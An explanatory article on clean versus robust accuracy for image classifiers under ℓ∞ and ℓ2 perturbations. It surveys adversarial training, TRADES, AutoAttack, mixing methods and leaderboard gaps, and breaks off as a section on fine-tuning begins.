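# Clean accuracy and robust accuracy under norm-bounded perturbations

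## What are a perturbation set, clean accuracy and robust accuracy?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. It is usually judged by its clean accuracy, the share of inputs not used in training that it labels correctly. Many papers call this standard or natural accuracy. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks with high clean accuracy would mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to see, if the change was chosen to fool the network. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples.

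Robust accuracy counts an input as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every change an adversary could make within stated limits. Networks trained to resist adversaries usually label fewer unaltered photographs correctly than ordinarily trained networks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that for some problems no training method can avoid this. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, attributed the apparent conflict to a loose definition of an adversarial change. Interpreting the evidence therefore depends on defining these terms carefully.

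### Norm balls and their radii

An input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. For a colour photograph, these are the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, scaled from 0 to 1. The adversary replaces $x$ with $x' = x + \delta$. The perturbation set of $x$ is the set of all replacements the adversary may choose, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also defines it. In principle it can be any set. For text, it might contain every sentence that results from inserting a word. Tsipras and colleagues say the right set depends on the domain, and then use a norm ball, as most of the field does.

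A norm is a measure of a vector's length. Two of them account for most of the research:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. The norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ is $B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon\}$. Under ℓ∞ the ball is a cube, so the adversary may change every coordinate at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$. Under ℓ2 the limit applies to all the changes combined, so the adversary can change a few coordinates a lot or all of them slightly.

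The customary radii are the ones used in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the ℓ∞ radius is 4/255. The denominator is 255 because computers store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means a change of at most eight steps in either direction. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes ℓ∞ with radius 8/255 as the most common case for CIFAR, and *VanillaBench* (2026) notes that the leaderboard's datasets have not changed for years.

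It is tempting to read 0.5 as a far more generous allowance than 8/255, which is about 0.031. It isn't, or not in any simple sense. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, hence 3,072 coordinates. An adversary who moves all of them by the full 8/255 reaches a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, and the Euclidean distance to that corner is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74,$$

more than three times the usual ℓ2 radius. Yet the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 also contains points that the ℓ∞ ball leaves out, because the adversary may put the whole budget into one coordinate and move it by 0.5, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit permits. Neither ball contains the other, so a robust accuracy under one norm can't be set beside a robust accuracy under the other as if they were marks on the same test.

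The same arithmetic also matters outside images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) proves guarantees for ℓ2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15 against an adversary limited to ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.05. Even the larger radius does not cover every change the adversary may make, because an ℓ∞ change of 0.05 spread over all the features in question has an ℓ2 length of up to 0.19–0.26.

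### Clean error, robust error and boundary error

Suppose that labelled inputs $(x, y)$ come from a data distribution, meaning a fixed probability distribution over pairs of an input and its label. The formulas are neater for errors than for accuracies (accuracy is one minus error). For a classifier $f$,

$$R_{\text{clean}}(f) = \Pr[f(x) \ne y], \qquad R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \Pr[\text{some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ gives } f(x+\delta) \ne y].$$

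Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both estimated on a test set. They are equal at $\varepsilon = 0$, and as the radius $\varepsilon$ grows, robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) therefore recommends plotting the whole curve of robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$. Benchmarks usually report a single point on this curve.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, use a second form of the robust error that makes its geometry plainer. For each label $y$, let $M_y$ be the region of input space where $f$ gives some other label. An input with true label $y$ is a clean error if it lies in $M_y$. It is a robust error if it lies in $M_y$ or within $\varepsilon$ of it, since the adversary can then push it over the edge. Write $M_y + B_\varepsilon$ for the region $M_y$ enlarged by $\varepsilon$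 on every side. Then

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \sum_y \Pr(y)\,\Pr(x \in M_y + B_\varepsilon \mid y).$$

The robust error is the probability that an input falls in the misclassified region or within $\varepsilon$ of it. This makes it much harder to minimise than the clean error, which is lowest when each point gets its most likely label. As Dobriban and colleagues stress, choosing labels point by point fails for the robust error because the label at one point affects whether its neighbours count as errors.

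The enlarged region splits into the original region and the rim around it, and the errors split the same way. Take any input that counts as a robust error. Either $f$ already mislabels it with no perturbation, which makes it a clean error, or $f$ labels it correctly and goes wrong somewhere else in the ball. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the probability of the latter the boundary error. No input falls under both heads, so

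$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{clean}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) defines the same quantity, boundary risk, as robust error minus clean error. Because this difference is a probability, it can't be negative, so a classifier's robust accuracy never exceeds its clean accuracy.

This follows from the definitions and holds for every classifier, so it doesn't establish a trade-off. The open question is whether the classifier with the highest robust accuracy must fall short of the highest clean accuracy available.

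A toy example shows how to calculate clean and robust accuracy and how they can conflict. Suppose there are six inputs, each a single number, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The classifier labels numbers above 0 "positive" and numbers at 0 or below "negative".

| Input | True label | Prediction | Adversary's range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | negative | negative | −2.5 to −1.5 | correct throughout |
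| −1 | negative | negative | −1.5 to −0.5 | correct throughout |
| −0.2 | negative | negative | −0.7 to 0.3 | boundary error |
| −0.5 | positive | negative | −1 to 0 | clean error |
| 0.3 | positive | positive | −0.2 to 0.8 | boundary error |
| 1.5 | positive | positive | 1 to 2 | correct throughout |

With the threshold at 0, the clean error is 1/6, the boundary error is 2/6 and the robust error is 3/6. Moving the threshold to 0.4 makes the negative input at −0.2 safe, since the adversary can move it only as far as 0.3. But the positive input at 0.3 is now misclassified even without a perturbation. Clean error rises to 2/6, boundary error drops to zero, and robust error falls to 2/6. No threshold has a lower robust error, and every threshold with a clean error of 1/6 has a robust error of 3/6, so choosing a threshold for these six points means trading clean error against robust error.

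The prediction for the positive input at −0.5 is wrong, but it stays the same over the input's whole range, from −1 to 0. Robust accuracy as defined above requires a prediction to be both correct and constant over the ball, but many papers use "robust" for stability alone. For example, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines a robustness certificate as a proof that $f(x+\delta) = f(x)$ for every allowed $\delta$, without reference to the true label. Under this definition, a classifier that answers "cat" to everything could be certified for every image at every radius. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy and robust accuracy would both be 10%, and its boundary error would be zero.

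### Which label counts

The formula for robust error compares the prediction at $x + \delta$ with the label of $x$, so it assumes that the true label is the same throughout the ball. Croce and colleagues state that the usual radii are meant to be small enough that the label should not change. Whether it changes in real datasets has to be measured. If it does, the formula can count a correct prediction at $x + \delta$ as an error.

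*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups existing definitions by what each one compares with the prediction at the perturbed input $x'$. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) discusses two of the same definitions under other names, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows which terms correspond to each other.

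| The prediction at x′ is an error if it differs from | Name in Diochnos and colleagues | Name in Gourdeau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| the true label of x | corrupted-instance risk | constant-in-the-ball risk |
| the true label of x′ | error-region risk | exact-in-the-ball risk |
| the prediction at x | prediction-change risk | – |

The top row is the robust error of the benchmarks. All three definitions agree if the classifier is right on every unperturbed input and the label never changes within the ball, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. Otherwise they can differ completely. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the input is a string of bits and the label depends on whether the number of ones is odd, so flipping any bit changes the true label. A classifier that computes parity perfectly therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 100%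 against an adversary who may flip one bit, but an error-region risk of zero. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that once the ball covers the whole input space, the best classifier is a constant function under corrupted-instance risk and the true labelling under error-region risk.

The discrepancy can also go the other way. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output yes only when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the learned rule lists 100 bits, but the correct rule lists only four of them. For a random input, the learned rule outputs no, and an adversary must flip about 50 bits on average to change that output. The learned rule therefore looks very robust by the prediction-change definition. But flipping about two bits on average sets all four relevant bits to 1, which makes the correct output yes while the learned rule still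 outputs no.

Diochnos and colleagues, like Gourdeau and colleagues, prefer the error-region definition. It is hard to apply in practice because it requires the true label of every perturbed input, and for photographs nobody has labels for all the points in a ball. Suggala and colleagues proposed a definition that uses a reference classifier, such as human vision. Under this definition, a perturbation counts as adversarial only if the reference gives the same label before and after it, and the classifier under test agreed with the reference on the unperturbed input. They prove that when the reference is the Bayes classifier, the one with the highest clean accuracy possible for the data distribution, minimising any weighted sum of clean error and this amended risk yields a Bayes classifier. The trade-off disappears, though largely because the amended definition no longer penalises errors on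 the inputs where clean accuracy and robustness conflict. Results that assert or deny a trade-off therefore have to be read alongside the definition they use. From here on, robust accuracy means the benchmark version, which uses the label of the unperturbed input.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L$, a smooth penalty that shrinks as the network grows more confident of the correct label. Adversarial training puts the adversary inside that objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

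$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. For each training image, projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the ball and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. The weights then take an ordinary training step on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Each new batch needs its own search, so the method requires a lot of computation.

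The search is not guaranteed to find the worst point, because the loss has many separate peaks within a ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the canonical defence among those without a formal guarantee. Zhang and colleagues derived a well-known variant, TRADES, from the split into clean and boundary error. It minimises one term for mistakes on the original inputs plus another for disagreement between the predictions at $x$ and at the worst point nearby, with a weight that sets how much clean accuracy to give up.

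### Bounds on robust accuracy

Although robust accuracy is easy to define, it is very hard to compute. A ball contains far too many points to check one by one, and Croce and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers bound it from above and below.

From above, they attack. Attacked accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack has done its best. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks in which each takes on only the inputs that survived the ones before. An input that survives may still have a fatal perturbation that the search missed, so attacked accuracy can overstate robust accuracy and can never understate it. From below, they prove. A verifier is a program that tries to show mathematically that the correct label wins at every point of the ball, and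 certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which the proof succeeds. The prediction must be correct as well as stable: *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* counts an input only when both hold. Every input with a proof is truly robust, and every truly robust input survives every attack, so

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}.$$

Papers on certification often report both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy. For instance, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports clean, certified and AutoAttack accuracy for its networks. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified and AutoAttack figures.

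Much of the literature, including RobustBench, reports accuracy under attack as "robust accuracy". This figure can overestimate the true value, and it can only fall as attacks improve. Sometimes it barely changes, as with the top network in the RobustBench paper's CIFAR-10 table, which scored 66.58% against AutoAttack and 66.56% after its developers' additional attack. Other defences have lost much of their measured accuracy under attacks designed specifically for them, which is why Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks on every entry. Certified figures can underestimate robust accuracy, often by a wide margin when the network wasn't trained for certification.

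## How much clean accuracy do robustly trained networks lose?

The loss depends heavily on which ordinary network one compares with. As of April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench labels 93.68% of unmodified test photographs correctly. That is 1.1 points below the one ordinarily trained network on the same list (94.78%) and 5.8 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 result that *VanillaBench* found in the literature (99.50%).

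Niklas Bunzel published *VanillaBench* in July 2026 because papers on robustness seldom give such a comparison. For each of 186 networks from RobustBench, he subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary network from that of the robust one, so a negative gap is a loss. He uses several references for the ordinary network, including the best and the median ordinary results on a site that collects published scores. The most informative reference is an ordinary network with the same architecture, since the two differ mainly in their training. The table gives mean gaps in percentage points for the four tracks, each a dataset with its usual norm and radius.

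| Track | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean attacked accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to matched architecture | Same, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
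| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. Every mean change in clean accuracy is negative, and only two individual results are higher than their matched reference, both by less than half a point.

The matching is only approximate for 94 of the 184 networks. Nobody has published an ordinary accuracy for their exact architectures, so Bunzel uses the accuracy of a related architecture instead. For example, among WideResNets, which are convolutional networks named by depth and width, he uses the CIFAR-10 accuracy of WideResNet-40-8, 95.34%, for the much larger WideResNet-70-16.

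The substitution seems to have gone wrong on CIFAR-100. The top network there has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, the CIFAR-10 figure. The largest matched gap on the track, 34.48 points, belongs to another WideResNet-70-16 with a clean accuracy of 60.86%, and it implies the same 95.34%. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which is smaller, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the top network would trail it by 5.6 points. The mean of −17.47 is therefore probably too pessimistic. The exact matches avoid the problem and put the average loss at about 4 to 14 points depending on the track, though there are only ten of them for CIFAR-100.

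For ImageNet all the matches are exact, but the loss may instead be understated. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from a software library that offers two sets of weights for many networks, and he used the set from the older training recipe, which gives lower accuracy than the improved one. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) offers a more controlled comparison, because one team trained the same networks both ways. Three sizes of XCiT, a type of vision transformer, reached 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% on ImageNet with ordinary training, and the paper reports a loss of about 10 points from adversarial training.

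Some captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the text lists one at 93.6%. The tables are more trustworthy because they agree with RobustBench where the two overlap. The collection is also less uniform than the phrase "186 robust models" suggests. RobustBench's own CIFAR-10 list also has 98 defences, and four of them keep less than 2% accuracy under attack. Dropping those four would change the mean clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

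The ten most robust networks on each track lose less clean accuracy than the track's average entry. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, they fall 5.85 points below the best ordinary network, compared with 12.01 for the whole track. On ImageNet, they lose 13.06 points, compared with 17.88. If robustness required a fixed loss of clean accuracy, the most robust networks should have lost the most. They are probably larger and better trained, which improves both clean and robust accuracy. Comparing published networks can't show how much clean accuracy a given network would lose by becoming more robust. Measuring that requires holding the network fixed and changing how it is trained.

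### What AutoAttack measures

All the attacked accuracies in *VanillaBench* come from AutoAttack, the standard sequence of four attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists them as APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB and Square Attack. APGD is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. APGD-CE raises the usual training loss, while APGD-T pushes the image towards one wrong class at a time. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label, then checks whether it lies inside the ball. Square Attack makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's outputs, so it can succeed where a defence has made gradients useless.

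The same work tried a simpler attack, BETA, on the leading RobustBench networks and found almost the same robust accuracies as AutoAttack with far fewer steps. This is some evidence that AutoAttack doesn't overestimate robust accuracy by much on conventional adversarially trained networks. It can overestimate it substantially on unusual ones, so RobustBench also records the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted attack has achieved.

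The difference matters at the very top of the CIFAR-10 list:

| CIFAR-10 network, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% |
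| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The current CIFAR-10 leader in robust accuracy is the plain network in the first row, although *VanillaBench* names the one in the second row, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% attacked accuracy. The second network uses MeanSparse, an operation inserted into a trained network that flattens small variations of each internal feature around its mean. Flattening also removes the gradient signal an attacker would follow. An attack that replaces the flattening step with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients lowers accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. The only other MeanSparse entry on the CIFAR-10 list and the one on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100 also fell below the same networks without MeanSparse.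 The CIFAR-100 network scores 42.66% without the operation and 42.25% with it.

The top-ranked network dates from 2024, and the ranking has changed little since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists two other networks in fifth and ninth place on CIFAR-10, the same places they held in April.

### Setting the balance with TRADES

Most methods have some setting that moves a network along the scale from accurate to robust. It is most explicit in TRADES, the variant of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues. The training objective is

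$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big].$$

The second term doesn't include the true label $y$, so it penalises disagreement between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ whether or not the prediction at $x$ is right. Zhang and colleagues write the weight $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$. At $\beta = 0$ the method is ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows, the network gets closer to giving the same answer for every input, which would be stable under perturbation but useless for classification.

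In each training step, the algorithm moves $x'$ a tiny random distance away from $x$ before searching. The search could not start at $x' = x$, because the two outputs are identical there and the gradient is zero. The algorithm then takes several projected gradient steps to increase the difference between the outputs and updates the weights using both terms.

The theory behind the objective starts from the split of robust error into clean error and boundary error. Take two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and let the sign of a score $f(x)$ be the prediction. Let $\phi$ be a smooth or piecewise-linear loss that stands in for counting mistakes, such as the hinge loss $\max(1 - f(x)y,\, 0)$. Write $R_\phi(f)$ for its average, and $R_\phi^*$ and $R_{\text{clean}}^*$ for the lowest average loss and the lowest clean error that any classifier could reach. Zhang and colleagues prove that

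$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R_{\text{clean}}^* \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big).$$

The left side is the classifier's robust error minus the best possible clean error. The first term on the right bounds the excess clean error. The function $\psi$ is increasing and depends on the choice of $\phi$, and its inverse $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess loss into a bound on excess clean error. For the hinge loss, $\psi^{-1}$ is the identity. The second term bounds the boundary error. If some point $x'$ in the ball has a different predicted sign from $x$, then $f(x')f(x) \le 0$ and $\phi$ is at least 1, so every boundary error adds at least 1 to the quantity being averaged.

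The theorem gives an upper limit on robust error. It doesn't show that lowering either clean or robust error must raise the other, though the phrase "principled trade-off" in the paper's title may suggest this. It also holds for every positive $\lambda$, so it doesn't determine which balance is best. A companion theorem shows that no bound of this form could be tighter for all distributions, since for some distribution and classifier it is almost exact. The bound was looser on a test of telling handwritten 1s from 3s, at about 1.2% compared with a measured robust error of about 0.6%. The version used for photographs differs from the theorem in that it handles many classes, drops $\psi^{-1}$, uses $1/\lambda$ as an outside multiplier and searches the ball only approximately.

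The weight does work as intended in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

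Here the network is fixed and only the weight changes, so the tradeoff is easier to see than on a leaderboard. The loss of clean accuracy for each point of attacked accuracy gained also grows with the weight. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of attacked accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, attacked accuracy rises from 91.09% to 95.65% over the same range of weights while clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point, so the larger loss is not due to the method alone.

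### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Instead of asking one network to do both jobs, one can train two and combine them. Suppose an ordinary network gives class probabilities $p_{\text{acc}}(x)$ and an adversarially trained one gives $p_{\text{rob}}(x)$. The mixed classifier uses

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{acc}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x)$$

and picks the class with the highest result. It might seem that an attacker could just fool the ordinary half, but the damage has a limit. A probability can't exceed 1, so the ordinary network can shift the comparison between two classes by at most $1-\alpha$. If the robust network puts the correct class ahead of all others by more than $m$ throughout the ball, the mixture is safe whenever $\alpha m \ge 1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a lead of 0.25 is enough. With $\alpha$ at one half or less no lead would be, so the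 robust network must have the larger say.

Suppose that under the worst attack the robust network gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.2, while the ordinary network is certain of "dog". A mixture that weights the robust network by 0.8 and the ordinary one by 0.2 gives cat $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ and dog $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36$, so cat still wins. On an unmodified photograph of a cat, the robust network may slightly favor the wrong answer, giving cat 0.35 and dog 0.40. If the ordinary network gives cat 0.95 and dog 0.03, the mixture gives cat 0.47 and dog about 0.33, which corrects the mistake. The scheme works to the extent that the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

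Two methods build on this. Adaptive smoothing trains a small third network to set $\alpha$ separately for each input. MixedNUTS needs no extra training. Before mixing the two networks' outputs, it passes the robust network's scores through a nonlinear function that widens the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence predictions.

The effect is clearest in the CIFAR-100 entries on RobustBench. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% accuracy under attack. MixedNUTS, whose robust half is a network of that kind, has 83.08% and 41.80%, so it gains nearly 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one under attack. Adaptive smoothing trades more robustness for clean accuracy, with 85.21% and 38.72%. The gain is smaller on CIFAR-10, where MixedNUTS gains about 2 points of clean accuracy over comparable robust networks and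 loses 1 or more under attack.

Neither method raises both accuracies, but both lose far less accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy gained than lowering the weight in TRADES, where ResNet-18 lost 18 points under attack to gain its last 4 points of clean accuracy. The comparison is unequal, however, because a mixture includes a second large network, ResNet-152, and runs both networks on every image. A fair test would use the same computation and training data for a single robust network, and the leaderboard has no such entry. Mixing also leaves clean accuracy below that of the best ordinary classifiers, by 10.87 points for adaptive smoothing on CIFAR-100.

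### Recent variants of adversarial training

Other work tries to improve the single network. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from an experiment on training images near the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. An image counted as near if a perturbation of a tenth of the usual radius could change its predicted class. Weakening the training perturbations for only those images left the finished ResNet-18 about as robust as before and could make it more accurate on clean images. Weakening them for the other images badly damaged robustness. Conventional adversarial training therefore appears to lose some clean accuracy by using perturbations that don't improve robustness.

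The RAAT method therefore uses a smaller, fixed radius for the near images. It also adds a penalty for uneven behaviour inside the ball. The algorithm makes two altered copies of an image (by cropping or flipping, for instance), attacks both, and blends the results. The network's prediction for this blend should roughly match a blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

The team reran four earlier methods on the same two networks, averaging three runs of each. Each cell gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, first on clean images and then under AutoAttack.

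| Method | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 82.92% / 46.74% | 87.49% / 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 85.35% / 51.88% |
| MART | 77.93% / 46.70% | 82.78% / 50.89% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% / 47.72% | 86.90% / 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% | 87.54% / 51.76% |

On CIFAR-10, RAAT slightly improves both clean and attacked accuracy over plain adversarial training on both networks. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy rises by 0.8 points and attacked accuracy by 1.2. RAAT's lead over Cons-AT, which also rewards consistent predictions, is under 0.3 points on each measure, about the size of the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network, RAAT's clean accuracy is no better than that of plain adversarial training (59.89% against 59.95%). *VanillaBench* reports 93.02% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so by that figure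 RAAT reduces the loss in clean accuracy from 10.1 points to 9.3.

TRADES also has a smaller advantage in the 2026 rerun. In the original paper, it beat the network of Mądry and colleagues by nearly 10 points under attack but lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. With a lower weight, it beat that network on both measures. In the rerun, it gains less than 1 point under attack over plain adversarial training and loses 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy. The networks and attacks aren't identical, but much of the early advantage seems to have come from an older, weaker baseline. Plain adversarial training now scores 50.96% under AutoAttack, while the original network from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% despite being deeper.

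Claims about the state of the art rest on weaker comparisons than this. *Robust Alignment* adds its technique to ReBAT, a strong existing method, for a comparison with 11 other methods. It reports 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% accuracy under attack on a variant of ResNet-18. ReBAT alone has 82.09% and 50.72%, and RPAT, published in 2025, has 82.27% and 50.75%. Both accuracies rise again, by less than a point each, but many of the figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, so the methods were not all tuned together. Differences this small can easily arise by accident. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested on a fixed quarter of the test images to save computation, and its accuracies were about half a point above the RobustBench scores.

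### Large vision and vision-language encoders

Using larger networks and more training data has made much more difference than new training objectives. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers on up to about a billion captioned images from the web. They reduced the computation by doing most of the training on shrunken images with weak attacks, then finishing briefly at full size with stronger ones. Their largest network, with a billion parameters, reaches 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at radius 4/255. The most robust ImageNet network in *VanillaBench* reaches 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy.

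Clean and robust accuracy both rose with nearly every increase in scale. The smallest transformer trained on ImageNet alone scored 73.0% on clean images and 52.5% under a 20-step attack, while a much larger one trained with the web images scored 83.3% and 68.2%. But at any one size, gaining robust accuracy still meant losing clean accuracy. The smallest network scored 75.0% clean and 50.6% attacked when its final training phase used one-step attacks, and 73.0% and 52.5% when it used three-step attacks. Ordinary networks also improve with scale, and the paper doesn't train one of the same size on the same images, so how much clean accuracy the largest robust network lost is unknown. Its clean accuracy is about 7 points below the best ImageNet result for an ordinary network.

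Researchers have since applied adversarial training to vision-language encoders. OpenAI's CLIP encoder learns to match images with captions, and can then classify a photograph by finding the class name that fits it best. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a similar encoder, ΔCLIP, on perturbed images from the start. Two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, briefly adapted the already trained CLIP using ImageNet. The superscripts below mark versions trained at radius 2/255 and 4/255.

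| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | ImageNet-A, clean | ImageNet-R, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| TeCoA² | 80.1% | 35.7% | 32.5% | 80.1% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% | 74.4% |
| FARE² | 74.5% | 17.4% | 40.6% | 85.5% |
| FARE⁴ | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 80.2% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% | 91.3% |

On ImageNet alone, ΔCLIP seems to gain 60 points of accuracy under attack while losing less than 2 points of clean accuracy, a loss the paper describes as "little-to-no". But it scores 31 points below OpenAI's encoder on ImageNet-A, which consists of natural photographs chosen because they are hard for ordinary networks, and 2 points above it on ImageNet-R, which has paintings, cartoons and other renditions. We can't confidently attribute the 31-point gap to adversarial training, since OpenCLIP, an ordinarily trained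 encoder built on a different set of web images, gets only 46.5% on ImageNet-A. ΔCLIP is also larger than OpenAI's encoder and had about three times as many training images, so an ordinary encoder of the same size, trained on as many images, might well have been more accurate on all of these tests.

For both TeCoA and FARE, doubling the training radius raises accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy. TeCoA² is more accurate than the original CLIP on clean ImageNet photographs, but its adaptation used ImageNet labels. On ImageNet-A it loses more than half of the original CLIP's accuracy, so testing clean accuracy on only one dataset can miss this kind of loss.

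### What ordinary fine-tuning does to robustness

Instead of training a network from scratch, many practitioners fine-tune one, which means taking a network already trained on a large dataset and training it a little further on their own task. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, studied how this affects robustness when no adversarial training is involved. They used seven strategies to fine-tune a vision transformer that had been trained on 14 million images, producing 231 models. One strategy updates every weight, one updates only the last layer, and the other five change or add under 4% of the weights. They used five datasets to test the models against attacks and a sixth, DomainNet, to test them on images in an unfamiliar style.

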